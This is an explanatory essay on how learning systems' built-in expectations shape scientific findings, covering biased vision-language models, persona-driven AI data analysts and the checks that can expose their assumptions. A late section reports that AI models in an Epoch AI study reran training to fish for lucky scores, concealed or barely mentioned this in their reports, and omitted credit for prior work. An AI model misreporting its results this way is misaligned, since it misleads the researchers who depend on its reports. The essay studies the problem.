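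A new particle may also appear among ordinary events rather than rare ones. *Unsupervised in-distribution anomaly detection of new physics through conditional density estimation* (Stein, Seljak and Dai, 2020) describes an entry in a blind challenge whose organisers had hidden a simulated particle in a million simulated collisions. The particle appeared in only 0.08% of them, or about 800, and these lay in a region full of ordinary events, where a search for thinly populated regions would have missed them. The team estimated how densely events were packed for each value of another quantity, looked for a group that stood out from the events around it, and found the particle. Their method suits a particle that produces a compact group of similar events. If new physics instead slightly changed every kind of collision, there would be no such group, and physicists would need a detector based on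 a different definition of an anomaly.

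## Do AI models report the data or what they already expect?

The general-purpose AI models that scientists now use to read images and analyse data learned from an enormous amount of human writing and pictures. Unlike a detector trained only on particle collisions, they start out with expectations about animals, diets, politics and most other things people write about. These expectations are often useful, since most animals in photographs have the usual number of legs. But if a model reports its expectation instead of the data, nobody can use the report to test whether the expectation is true.

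### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

Researchers can test whether an observer reports the data or what it already expects by showing it something that breaks a familiar rule, as Bruner and Postman did with their trick cards. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. People discarded the unclear pictures, leaving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The researchers then asked the models how many legs each animal had, without hinting that anything was unusual.

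Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of early 2025 on ordinary and altered pictures. The models answered every question about the ordinary pictures correctly, but gave the right number for altered animals only about 2% of the time. Other alterations included adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and taking a piece off a chessboard. Across all seven kinds of altered picture, the models averaged 17% correct, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version or pattern.

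One of the seven kinds was optical illusions. Vo and colleagues drew versions of the Müller-Lyer figure and five others in which the famous answer was wrong, for example because the lines or circles really did differ. The models were right about only 24% of these. Knowing about an illusion does not change how the lines look to a person, and Fodor thought human vision was encapsulated in this way. The models' answers were not encapsulated, since their knowledge of the illusions seems to have overridden what was drawn.

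The card experiments could not show whether people saw the card wrongly or only reported it wrongly. In a neural network, researchers can investigate this by examining the model's internal activity. A vision-language model usually has one component that turns the picture into numbers and another, trained largely on text, that produces the answer. Vo and colleagues could read the number of legs from the first component's output with 95% accuracy, so the model had encoded the extra leg, but this rarely affected its answer. Removing the background from the pictures raised the accuracy of the answers from 17% to 38%, which suggests that a recognisable scene helped to trigger the familiar answer.

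Newer models do better on the same test. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports scores for the company's own and rival systems, and *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Google's models in July.

| Model | Score on the 2025 test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (best of the original five) | 20% | Vo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
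| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60% | Lan and colleagues |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77% | *Seed2.0 Model Card* |

These scores may not be strictly comparable, because each group ran the test itself. The pictures have also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using new pictures. It has 554 pairs, each made up of an ordinary image and a version with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers are small, to make counting easy. People who saw each picture for a few seconds got 98.9% of the ordinary ones and 97.5% of the altered ones right, going by the majority answer. Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5%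 on the altered ones. When they got an altered picture wrong, they gave exactly the usual number 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, so a test on ordinary pictures would have revealed almost nothing about this weakness.

The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a missing part, but for only 22% to 36% of those with an extra one. A biologist who used such a model to screen photographs of frogs for missing legs would probably find too few cases, and the result would wrongly support the view that the frogs were healthy.

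Brewer and Lambert found that expectations affect human observers most when the evidence is poor. Here the images were clear enough for nearly everyone to answer correctly at a glance, but about 40% of the time the models still reported what they expected instead of what the image showed. Warning them that some images had been altered raised their accuracy only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning, but turning it on for four of them added only about four points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation must have come from recognising the picture.

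Other tests from 2026 gave similar results. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 78% on original pictures but 47% on altered ones. Showing models both versions side by side helped many of them, but only partly. Lan and colleagues made 600 images with unexpected details, such as a toaster where a laboratory should have a microscope, and six models scored between 18% and 31% on questions about them. Those scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly. They show that people can still easily find pictures that current models misread, but not how often such pictures come up. None of these tests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

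### Many analysts, one set of data

Counting the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog has one right answer, but many questions in medicine and social science have no single right analysis, so expectations can enter through a series of reasonable choices. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported that 29 teams of human researchers had used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a similar project in which 73 teams studied whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and their estimates also varied widely.

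Researchers disagree about whether the analysts' own beliefs explain such differences. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) says both projects found only a weak link between analysts' prior beliefs and their reported results. But in 2026 George Borjas and Breznau reported that ideology mattered in the immigration project. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) compared 42 of the project's teams, which they classed as pro- or anti-immigration. The two groups' estimates of how a one-percentage-point rise in the share of immigrants changes support for welfare differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

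Part of the disagreement may come from which teams are compared. Comparing two opposed groups leaves out everyone in the middle, and a difference between the extremes can look weak when measured across all the teams. A deeper difficulty is that nobody assigned the teams their beliefs. Researchers who favour immigration may also have different training, or prefer different statistical methods, for reasons unrelated to politics. With AI agents, experimenters can change the stated belief and keep everything else the same.

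Bertran and colleagues did this with 4,946 runs of AI agents based on four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each agent received a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and worked alone from cleaning the data to writing the report. The three data sets were Silberzahn's football data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and American election surveys, which the agents used to study television news and political views.

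The experimenters gave each agent one of five personas describing the kind of analyst it should be. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. A fourth was told to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis that was still defensible. The fifth had the same instructions, plus an order to keep quiet about them and to maximise the evidence, ending "I DONT CARE HOW". The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the fifth persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming trial. The sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly, so in this experiment an order to find support had a much larger effect than belief alone.

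Miao and colleagues got a different result using only beliefs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents a paragraph stating one side's view and 20 agents the other side's, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looked at the results as it went, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

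On all four questions, the 160 reports leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. For immigration, the effects reported by the two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points, about 72% of the gap between the human teams. When the experimenters shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare, the two groups' reported effects still differed by 0.8 points.

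### How a belief reaches the result

Because the computer logged every step, Miao and colleagues could see where the agents' results diverged. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when the agents chose which model to report.

The choice that mattered most was whether to measure immigration by its stock, the share of residents born abroad, or by its flow, the rate at which people arrive. After allowing for other choices, the odds of finding that immigration increases support for welfare were about nine times lower in analyses that used the stock and about five times higher in those that used the flow. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Both measures are reasonable, so a reader who saw only one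 of the reports would have no reason to object.

The logs also contain the agents' explanations. Two agents with opposite personas found the same slight tendency for support to be lower where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent took this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that it came from other differences between countries, and decided to look only at changes within each country over time. That decision was statistically sound, and a careful analyst with no view on immigration might have made it too. The bias lay in looking for a flaw only when the result was unwelcome, like the physicists who look for errors in their equipment only when a measurement is surprising. On average, the adjustment made a negative conclusion slightly more likely, so it did not reliably help the pro-immigration side.

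The two agent studies may disagree about how much a belief affects results because their instructions differed. Miao and colleagues told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. They also required 100 models, which gave a small preference many chances to affect the result. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, which removes choices such as whether to measure stock or flow. Fixing the quantity probably does not explain the whole disagreement, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated the immigration experiment with a fixed quantity. Telling a model what you expect when asking it to analyse data may therefore be fairly harmless in one quick analysis but much less so in a long search.

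### Can a reviewer catch it?

Bertran and colleagues had another AI model audit every run. It read the whole record, including the code and the discarded results, and scored the analysis on 13 points. It rejected about a third of the runs. The rate was 21% to 23% for the neutral, sceptical and convinced personas, but 53% and 57% for the two told to find support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

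Miao and colleagues gave their reviewers only a structured summary of each analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the gaps described above remained among those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31, though they often disagreed about which analyses were sound. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of seeing the full record, but a reviewer can't object to 99 discarded models without knowing they exist.

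Miao and colleagues therefore propose judging a result by its place among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. They define the *m*-value of a reported result as

*m* is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one and the share with a result at or above it.

If 10 of every 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.02, and the reported result is near the extreme of what the data can support. To estimate these shares for the immigration question, the researchers pooled the models fitted by pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents. Of the 4,392 models that remained after review, 71% gave a negative effect. Among the human teams' results, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from this pool.

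This is good evidence that the human reports were more extreme than the agents' typical analyses, but it doesn't show that the human teams searched for extreme results. About a fifth of the human teams' analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. The pool also depends on how many agents of each persona it includes and on weighting all their analyses equally, which is a choice, just as it was in Wolpert's average over all possible situations. The choice of AI model made little difference. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with agents running on GPT-5.4, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold for the *m*-value.

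Another approach is to give the analyst fewer decisions to make. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the published method of one human team from the football project and let them choose when to depart from it. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate.

### Beliefs that nobody assigned

An agent assigned a persona has been told what to think. It may be playing the part, as training to follow instructions would encourage, rather than acting on a belief acquired in training. These experiments show how an expectation can influence an analysis, but not which expectations a model already has or how strongly they influence it when the prompt supplies none. The altered pictures are better evidence on these two points, because the expectation that dogs have four legs came from the models' training rather than the prompt.

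In early trial runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published football findings from their training instead of analysing the data. Different language models given the same persona also sometimes reached quite different conclusions, although that could reflect statistical habits as much as beliefs about football or programming.

A more direct test would control what the model learns, which is impossible with people because the same person can't be educated from scratch twice. One way is to train a language model only on texts from before a chosen date, much like the systems from past centuries that Silver and Sutton imagined. Suppose a model trained only on texts from before 1905, when Einstein published special relativity, were given Fizeau's measurements of light in moving water. If it explained them by an ether that the water drags along, while an identical network trained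 on modern texts explained them by relativity, the difference could only come from the texts.

It would be harder to tell whether such a model could reach the later theory by itself. Success would mean little if later knowledge had leaked into the training text, for instance through a modern editor's introduction to an old book or a scan with the wrong date. The questions could also leak it. Someone who asks a model whose training text ends in 1904 whether all observers measure the same speed of light has already supplied much of Einstein's answer. Even choosing Fizeau's experiment from the thousands published by then takes hindsight. Liu and colleagues also used hindsight when they gave their networks exactly two positions of a planet.

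Far less text survives from before 1905 than exists today, so a model trained on it might also fail because it was weak, not because it had learned the ether theory. Researchers could check this by giving it problems that physicists of the time had solved with their own theories, after removing the solutions from the training texts. If it solved those but its answers still always assumed an ether, the ether theory would be the more likely cause of its failure.

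A simpler test would give such a model a table of results that its theory rules out and ask only for a summary. If the summary kept the surprising numbers, the model could still serve as an observer for people who doubt the theory, even if its explanation of the results was wrong. If the model changed the numbers to match the theory without saying so, it would be making the same mistake as a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog.

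## When does a finding made by a learning system deserve trust?

People could tell that the models had miscounted the altered animals' legs because they could count the legs themselves. Scientists often use learning systems to study things that nobody can check by looking. They can't rely on a system's neutrality in those cases, because every learner has assumptions. Thermometers depend on assumptions too, so if trust required neutrality, nobody could trust a thermometer or any learning system.

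### Do built-in assumptions do any harm?

Many philosophers of science now think neutrality was the wrong thing to ask for. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on observation, Nora Boyd and James Bogen ask what harm a theoretical assumption does to a result if the assumption is correct. In 2016 Bogen called evidence that incorporates scientists' judgements "impure", and argued that people can often learn more about the world from it than from pure evidence.

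The seal counter can show why. Suppose the images contain 1,000 smudges near the ice edge, of which 100 are seals, and 1,000 deep in the pack, of which 10 are seals. Suppose also that 80% of seals and 4% of other smudges have a typical seal shape. Near the edge, 80 seals and 36 other smudges have the shape, compared with 8 seals and about 40 other smudges deep in the pack. A program that counts every smudge with the shape makes about 98 mistakes, including missed seals. A program with the correct prior for each place counts those smudges only near the edge and makes 66 mistakes.

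Suppose the prior is wrong, and seals are as common deep in the pack as at the edge. The program still ignores every smudge there, so it produces the same map, with 116 seals at the edge and none further in. Nobody could discover the mistake from the map, but they could from the stage before it, because about 116 smudges deep in the pack would now have the seal shape instead of about 48.

An assumption can also be harmless whether or not it is true. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Ronald Laymon. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for the earth's motion through the ether by sending light along two arms at right angles, and had found no sign of it. Some physicists suggested that moving through the ether shortens objects by just enough to hide the effect. Morley and Dayton Miller set out to test this, but assumed no shortening when they calculated the length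 of their apparatus's arms. At the earth's orbital speed, the shortening would be about five parts in a billion. That could cancel the tiny effect they were looking for, but it could not noticeably change the arm length they used to calculate the effect's expected size.

Scientists can only sort the helpful and harmless assumptions from the damaging ones if they examine them, and AI may make them less likely to do so. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn of an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent every standpoint, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it. Scientists might fall for this illusion if they used a language model in place of human survey participants, as some researchers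 have proposed. Messeri and Crockett fear that science will produce more while scientists understand less. Their reasons for expecting the illusion come partly from research on how people overestimate their own understanding, but they do not measure how common it is among scientists.

Their warning is compatible with Bogen's view that impure evidence is good when the assumptions in it are sound. They explain why people might stop asking whether those assumptions are sound.

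### Does it matter if nobody can follow the steps?

Examining the assumptions is difficult when they are spread over billions of parameters. The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that this often doesn't matter, because scientists can get an idea from a neural network and then support it in some other way. In one of his examples, from the mathematics of knots, researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others, then looked at which of the others affected its predictions most. This gave the mathematicians an idea for a formula. They found counterexamples to their first version and proved a corrected one, and the proof doesn't depend on the network.

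Duede's argument doesn't cover cases where the network's output is itself the evidence, such as when astronomers use a network to estimate a black hole's spin and have no other measurement. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes two philosophers' replies. Juan Durán thinks people can be justified in believing the results of a reliable process even if they can't explain how it works. Evidence of reliability can come from how engineers designed and maintained the program, from experts' assessments, and from its acceptance in different scientific communities. Emily Sullivan thinks the important question is how much evidence connects the model to the thing it is about. A model can suggest how something might work, but only outside evidence can show that it does work that way.

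Both replies depend on checks that somebody has already made. A program that was reliable on past cases may also fail on new ones that differ from them, which is Hume's problem of induction again.

Researchers can also use software that explains a network's answers after the fact. Oh defends such methods as a source of hypotheses, but reports a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that some of the most popular ones can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. The explanation would therefore need checking too.

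### What each check can expose

Different checks expose different assumptions. The table applies five of them to the seal counter.

| Check | A fault it could expose | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paste pictures of seals into the images | The program overlooks seals like these | It overlooks seals nobody thought to paste in |
| Retrain with other priors or networks | The map depends on one designer's choice | The analysts mislabelled the training images |
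| Photograph the ice again | The pattern was a fluke | The program mistakes open water for a sign of seals |
| Count from a helicopter | The satellite images are misleading | Many seals are under water, out of sight of both |
| Report dark smudges instead of seals | The word "seal" hides a disputed judgement | The images don't show some of the animals |

Planting a known signal is useful because researchers know what is in the data they made. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that scientists can use such synthetic data to trace what each stage of their processing does. But the test can mislead if the planted examples don't represent the real ones. Suppose researchers paste in 100 dark adult seals and the program finds 90. They would reasonably divide all its counts by 0.9. If 200 of every 1,000 real seals are pale pups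 that the program never detects, it will find 720 of the 800 adults. The correction raises the total to 800, still 200 too low.

Retraining with a different prior or network shows how much the result depended on the original choice. The encyclopedia describes some more systematic versions of this test from a 2025 paper by Doboszewski and Elder. Scientists can weaken an assumption, see how much the result changes, and widen the reported margin of error to cover the change. They can also add an adjustable number to a theory to represent departures from it and check whether the data favor a value other than zero, which can reveal that the theory is wrong before anyone has thought of a better one.

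Agreement among the retrained models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learn from the same data make some of the same mistakes. Suppose ten networks each estimate the number of seals in a region, and each is typically wrong by 10. If their mistakes were unrelated, the average of the ten estimates would typically be wrong by 10/√10, or about 3. But suppose the mistakes have two sources. Errors in the shared labels push every network the same way by, typically, 9. Each network's random starting values add a separate error of about 4.4. (Independent errors combine by their squares, and 81 + 19 is 100.) Averaging ten networks shrinks only the second part, so the typical error becomes

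√(81 + 19/10) ≈ 9.1.

A thousand networks would still be wrong by about 9, because they all share that part of the error. A scientist who compared them would see only the part that differs between networks, and might conclude that the estimates were accurate to within 4 or 5. Models from different companies can share mistakes too. The ones that Alzahrani and colleagues tested mostly made the same mistake with altered pictures, so a vote among them would often have confirmed it.

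Fresh data can expose a lucky result, but new data from the same source will contain the same systematic faults. When microscopists aligned images of pure noise to a portrait of Einstein and averaged them, his face appeared more clearly as they added more images. A different instrument is better for finding faults of this kind. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began to study the splashes of falling drops. He lit each splash with a flash, drew what he had seen, and got symmetrical patterns. After switching to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that the splashes were irregular. His old drawings included some lopsided splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents. Photography removed the effect of his preference for symmetry, but any fault in the way he released the drops would have affected the photographs too.

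Winding back, or restating a result in terms that don't depend on any of the rival theories, reveals theoretical assumptions in the vocabulary but would not reveal a faulty instrument. Priestley and Lavoisier could have agreed on the water levels in a tube even if its markings were wrong.

### Results that are cheap to check

A mathematical proof written for a proof checker is about the easiest result to verify. The checker is a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. AlphaProof learned to produce proofs of this kind. People still have to check that the theorem, as written for the computer, means what they intended. In the proof checker Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A proof that *a* − *b* is never negative would therefore pass, even though the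 claim is false for ordinary subtraction. Reading the statement carefully usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

An AI discovery about cryptography in October 2026 was almost as easy to check. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to make secure digital signatures. To generate such a curve, someone picks an arbitrary number, called a seed, and a scrambling function turns it into part of the curve's formula. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had kept trying seeds until it found a curve it could break.

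According to the best-known story, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* presented the search for their origin as a password-cracking challenge with a $12,000 prize. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude without mentioning the story. The model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator that somebody had started with the computer's clock time.

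Anyone can repeat the calculation. For the curve P-256, it starts with 871,696,354, the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to the early hours of 16 August 1997. The generator then produces groups of twenty bytes, and the 1,842nd group is the published seed. The cryptographer who had announced the prize confirmed this with his own program. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists ten published seeds that come from six starting times.

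The match can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and all ten seeds are among the first 7,026 groups after their starting times, which gives about 440 billion combinations of time and position. A seed has 160 binary digits, and so about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. The chance that any of the combinations would match a particular seed by luck is therefore about 3 in 10³⁷. This calculation is convincing whatever one thinks of Claude, so Duede's argument applies fully.

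The joke theory had sent people looking for English sentences. The question given to the model left that story out, but the story was public and may have been in the model's training data, so we can't assume the result came from the model's freedom from the theory. Testing whether leaving the story out helped would require giving the same model the same question with the story included.

The finding people cared about most, that the curves contain no secret weakness, requires a further argument. Valsorda reasons that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it, it would have had only about a billion options. A trick that two cryptographers described in 2017 would have used about a trillion times as many. So the agency could have expected to find a weak curve only if about one in a billion was weak, in a way that nobody else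 has discovered in 25 years. The argument is strong but relies on a judgement about what cryptographers would have noticed, which no computer can verify. Valsorda also found no good explanation for why about half of the suitable seeds never appeared in the standards.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Checking what is in a powder takes much more expertise. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders and to X-ray the products. Learning systems suggest the recipes and identify the products from how their crystals scatter the X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Within months, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*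 that none of the compounds was new.

Many of the mistakes Leeman and colleagues found came from the assumption that the atoms in every compound are perfectly ordered. Potassium can replace some of the sodium in common salt (sodium chloride), and the two kinds of atom are then scattered at random over the same set of positions. Chemists call this compositional disorder. The A-Lab's targets came from a database of calculated materials that ignores such disorder, because the calculations can't put a fraction of an atom in one position. A predicted compound could therefore look new only because its atoms were ordered, when chemists already knew a disordered version. Leeman and colleagues think this was true of two thirds of the claimed successes.

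X-rays can often reveal the difference, since an ordered arrangement may produce extra peaks in the pattern, but they may not if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues also found that the automated analysis of the patterns was unreliable. They thought it needed to check whether known substances could explain each pattern. A powder intended as a compound of three elements might instead be a mixture of known compounds that each contain two of them, or some of the original ingredients. An excellent fit to the target does not rule this out, because different structures can produce the same pattern. Retraining the learning systems on the same database wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since every version would have learned from the same neat patterns.

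The chemist Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, answered early criticism with more data. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he agreed a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds, while the results for the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

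The two sides now agree that the experiment did not establish 41 discoveries. They still disagree about how often the A-Lab made what it set out to make, partly because they use words differently. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues would say that many of these are known compounds the lab misidentified. The platform may well be useful for finding recipes, which does not require a compound to be new. But specialists had to separate the claim that it finds recipes from the claim that it discovers compounds, and the correction came more than two years after the original paper.

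### Research reports written by AI

Checking takes the most work when the output is a whole research project. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a recent method by human authors that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this, the figure was 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

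The models' own reports were more favorable. Both models had rerun almost identical training many times, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Suppose a new method scores the same as the old one on average, and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the old method on average, so a report that mentions only that run will describe an improvement. One more run of the same method would probably show little or no improvement.

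The models' reasoning records show that both had recognised the effect of the reruns. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating or confusion. Both reports described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods.

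Newer models, whose training had probably included the human-written paper, scored higher but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based partly on the paper's, and did not mention its source. This was one task, and Owen and Bye call their results early and expect models to improve. But a more capable model would not necessarily write a more honest report.

Fresh runs can expose a lucky score, but they can't show that an idea is old. To recognize that, a reviewer needs to know the literature or see how the model reached its result. Epoch AI's researchers had the transcripts and a human result to compare with, but still had to check every claim themselves, which used up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Someone who receives only the finished report is in the same position as the reviewers who saw only one of an AI analyst's 100 statistical models and passed most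 of the reports.

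## Whose assumptions are built in, and who should choose them?

Epoch AI's researchers discovered the reruns because they had a record of what the models did. Few projects keep such a record of the choices behind the learning system itself. Different people make those choices, sometimes years apart. Every learner needs some bias, so each choice may skew the findings, whoever makes it.

### Where a choice becomes an assumption

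The table uses the seal counter to illustrate the stages at which Andrews finds theory in a project. It divides them a little more finely than Andrews does and adds the instructions that people give to AI agents.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it might build in |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Funders and the lead scientist | The number of seals matters more than their health |
| What to measure | Designers of the instrument | Every seal worth counting is visible from above |
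| The archive | Whoever stores the images, and whoever picks from them | Clear days are typical days |
| The labels | Analysts, students or paid annotators | A doubtful smudge is a shadow |
| The architecture | Engineers, often at another organisation | Neighbouring pixels belong to the same object |
| The cost of each error | Engineers, often by leaving a default setting alone | Missing a seal is exactly as bad as counting a shadow |
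| The instructions | The user, and the company that supplies the AI model | Seals probably gather near the edge |

Andrews points out that people who build learning systems often use a ready-made data set or combine several existing ones, so someone else has already decided what the numbers stand for. An engineer who downloads the seal images may never learn how the analysts treated doubtful smudges.

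Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that machine-learning specialists build systems for fields they know little about, such as criminal justice and credit, and also choose the measures of success. One of his examples is software meant to detect criminality or personality from a photograph of a face. Collecting a fairer set of photographs would not fix it, because it is built on the assumption that faces reveal these traits. Sublime thinks that calling such systems "theory-free" makes their biases harder to detect, especially when their accuracy scores are high. His worst cases come from policing and hiring, but a high score could also hide a badly chosen question in a laboratory.

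### A prior that people can read

Nobody can point to where the prior is in most neural networks, but TabPFN's designers wrote its prior as a computer program. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) present the system in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. It works on tables, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, and predicts the missing entries in one column from the rest of the table. Most learning systems train afresh on each table, but TabPFN trained once, on about 130 million artificial tables, and its parameters then stay fixed. It takes in a new table much as a language model takes in a prompt, and produces its predictions in one pass.

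The program that made the artificial tables is the prior. For each table, it picks a size and a level of difficulty, then draws a random diagram of quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. It assigns random values to the quantities at the start of the diagram and calculates the others by following the arrows. Each arrow stands for a randomly chosen operation, such as a small neural network or a set of yes-or-no rules, plus some noise. The program picks a few quantities as columns and one as the answer to predict. It may then distort a column, round its values into groups or delete entries, because real tables have faults like these.

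In training, the network received each table with some of the answers hidden and had to predict them. The best possible strategy is to apply Bayes' rule with the generator as the prior. If *D* is the visible part of the table, *x* a new row, *y* its answer, and φ any process that might have produced the table, then

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = the sum over all φ of P(*y* | *x*, φ) × P(φ | *D*).

The sum is too long to calculate for any realistic prior, so the network learns to approximate it.

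Suppose a much simpler generator made only two kinds of table, those whose second column is double the first and those whose second column is the first squared. A new table contains the row (2, 4), which fits both. If the generator made equal numbers of each kind, a well-trained network predicting the value paired with 3 would give 6 and 9 a probability of one half each. If the generator made doubling tables nine times as often as squaring tables, the network would give 6 a probability of 90% from the same evidence. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a similar system, concludes more generally that such a model works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from its prior.

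TabPFN performs well even though its prior contains nothing specific to medicine, physics or economics. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it classified cases in 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed the best rival methods, even when those had been tuned for four hours. In *When Data Is Scarce*, van Leeuwen and van Erp tested networks of this kind on samples of fewer than 500 cases and found them competitive even with statistical models that had the correct formula and a strong, accurate prior.

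But real data did influence the prior. Hollmann and colleagues tried many settings for the generator and kept those that led to the best predictions on a separate collection of real tables. Whoever chose those tables therefore slightly influenced TabPFN's assumptions.

Writing the prior down also let the designers correct it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that an earlier version handled rapidly oscillating data badly, so the designers changed the wave functions in the generator. They also added tables with a spatial layout, tables that change over time, and tables whose later rows differ from the earlier ones.

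Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Prior*, measured how much the choice of generator matters. They trained the same small network repeatedly on 40,000 artificial tables, changing only the generator each time, and tested it on 21 real tables. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average score was 0.576 with the original TabPFN generator and 0.834 with the best of their own, which mixed several kinds of relationship within one table. The full-sized TabPFN does far better than 0.576 would suggest because it trained on thousands of times as many tables, so the gap may be smaller for large systems.

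Experts could still disagree about which generator is more realistic. When Bouadi and colleagues compared artificial tables with four real ones, a rival generator matched the individual columns better, while their own matched the relationships between columns better. Zhang, Robinson and colleagues (2025) say in *Mitra* that the principles for designing such priors remain poorly understood.

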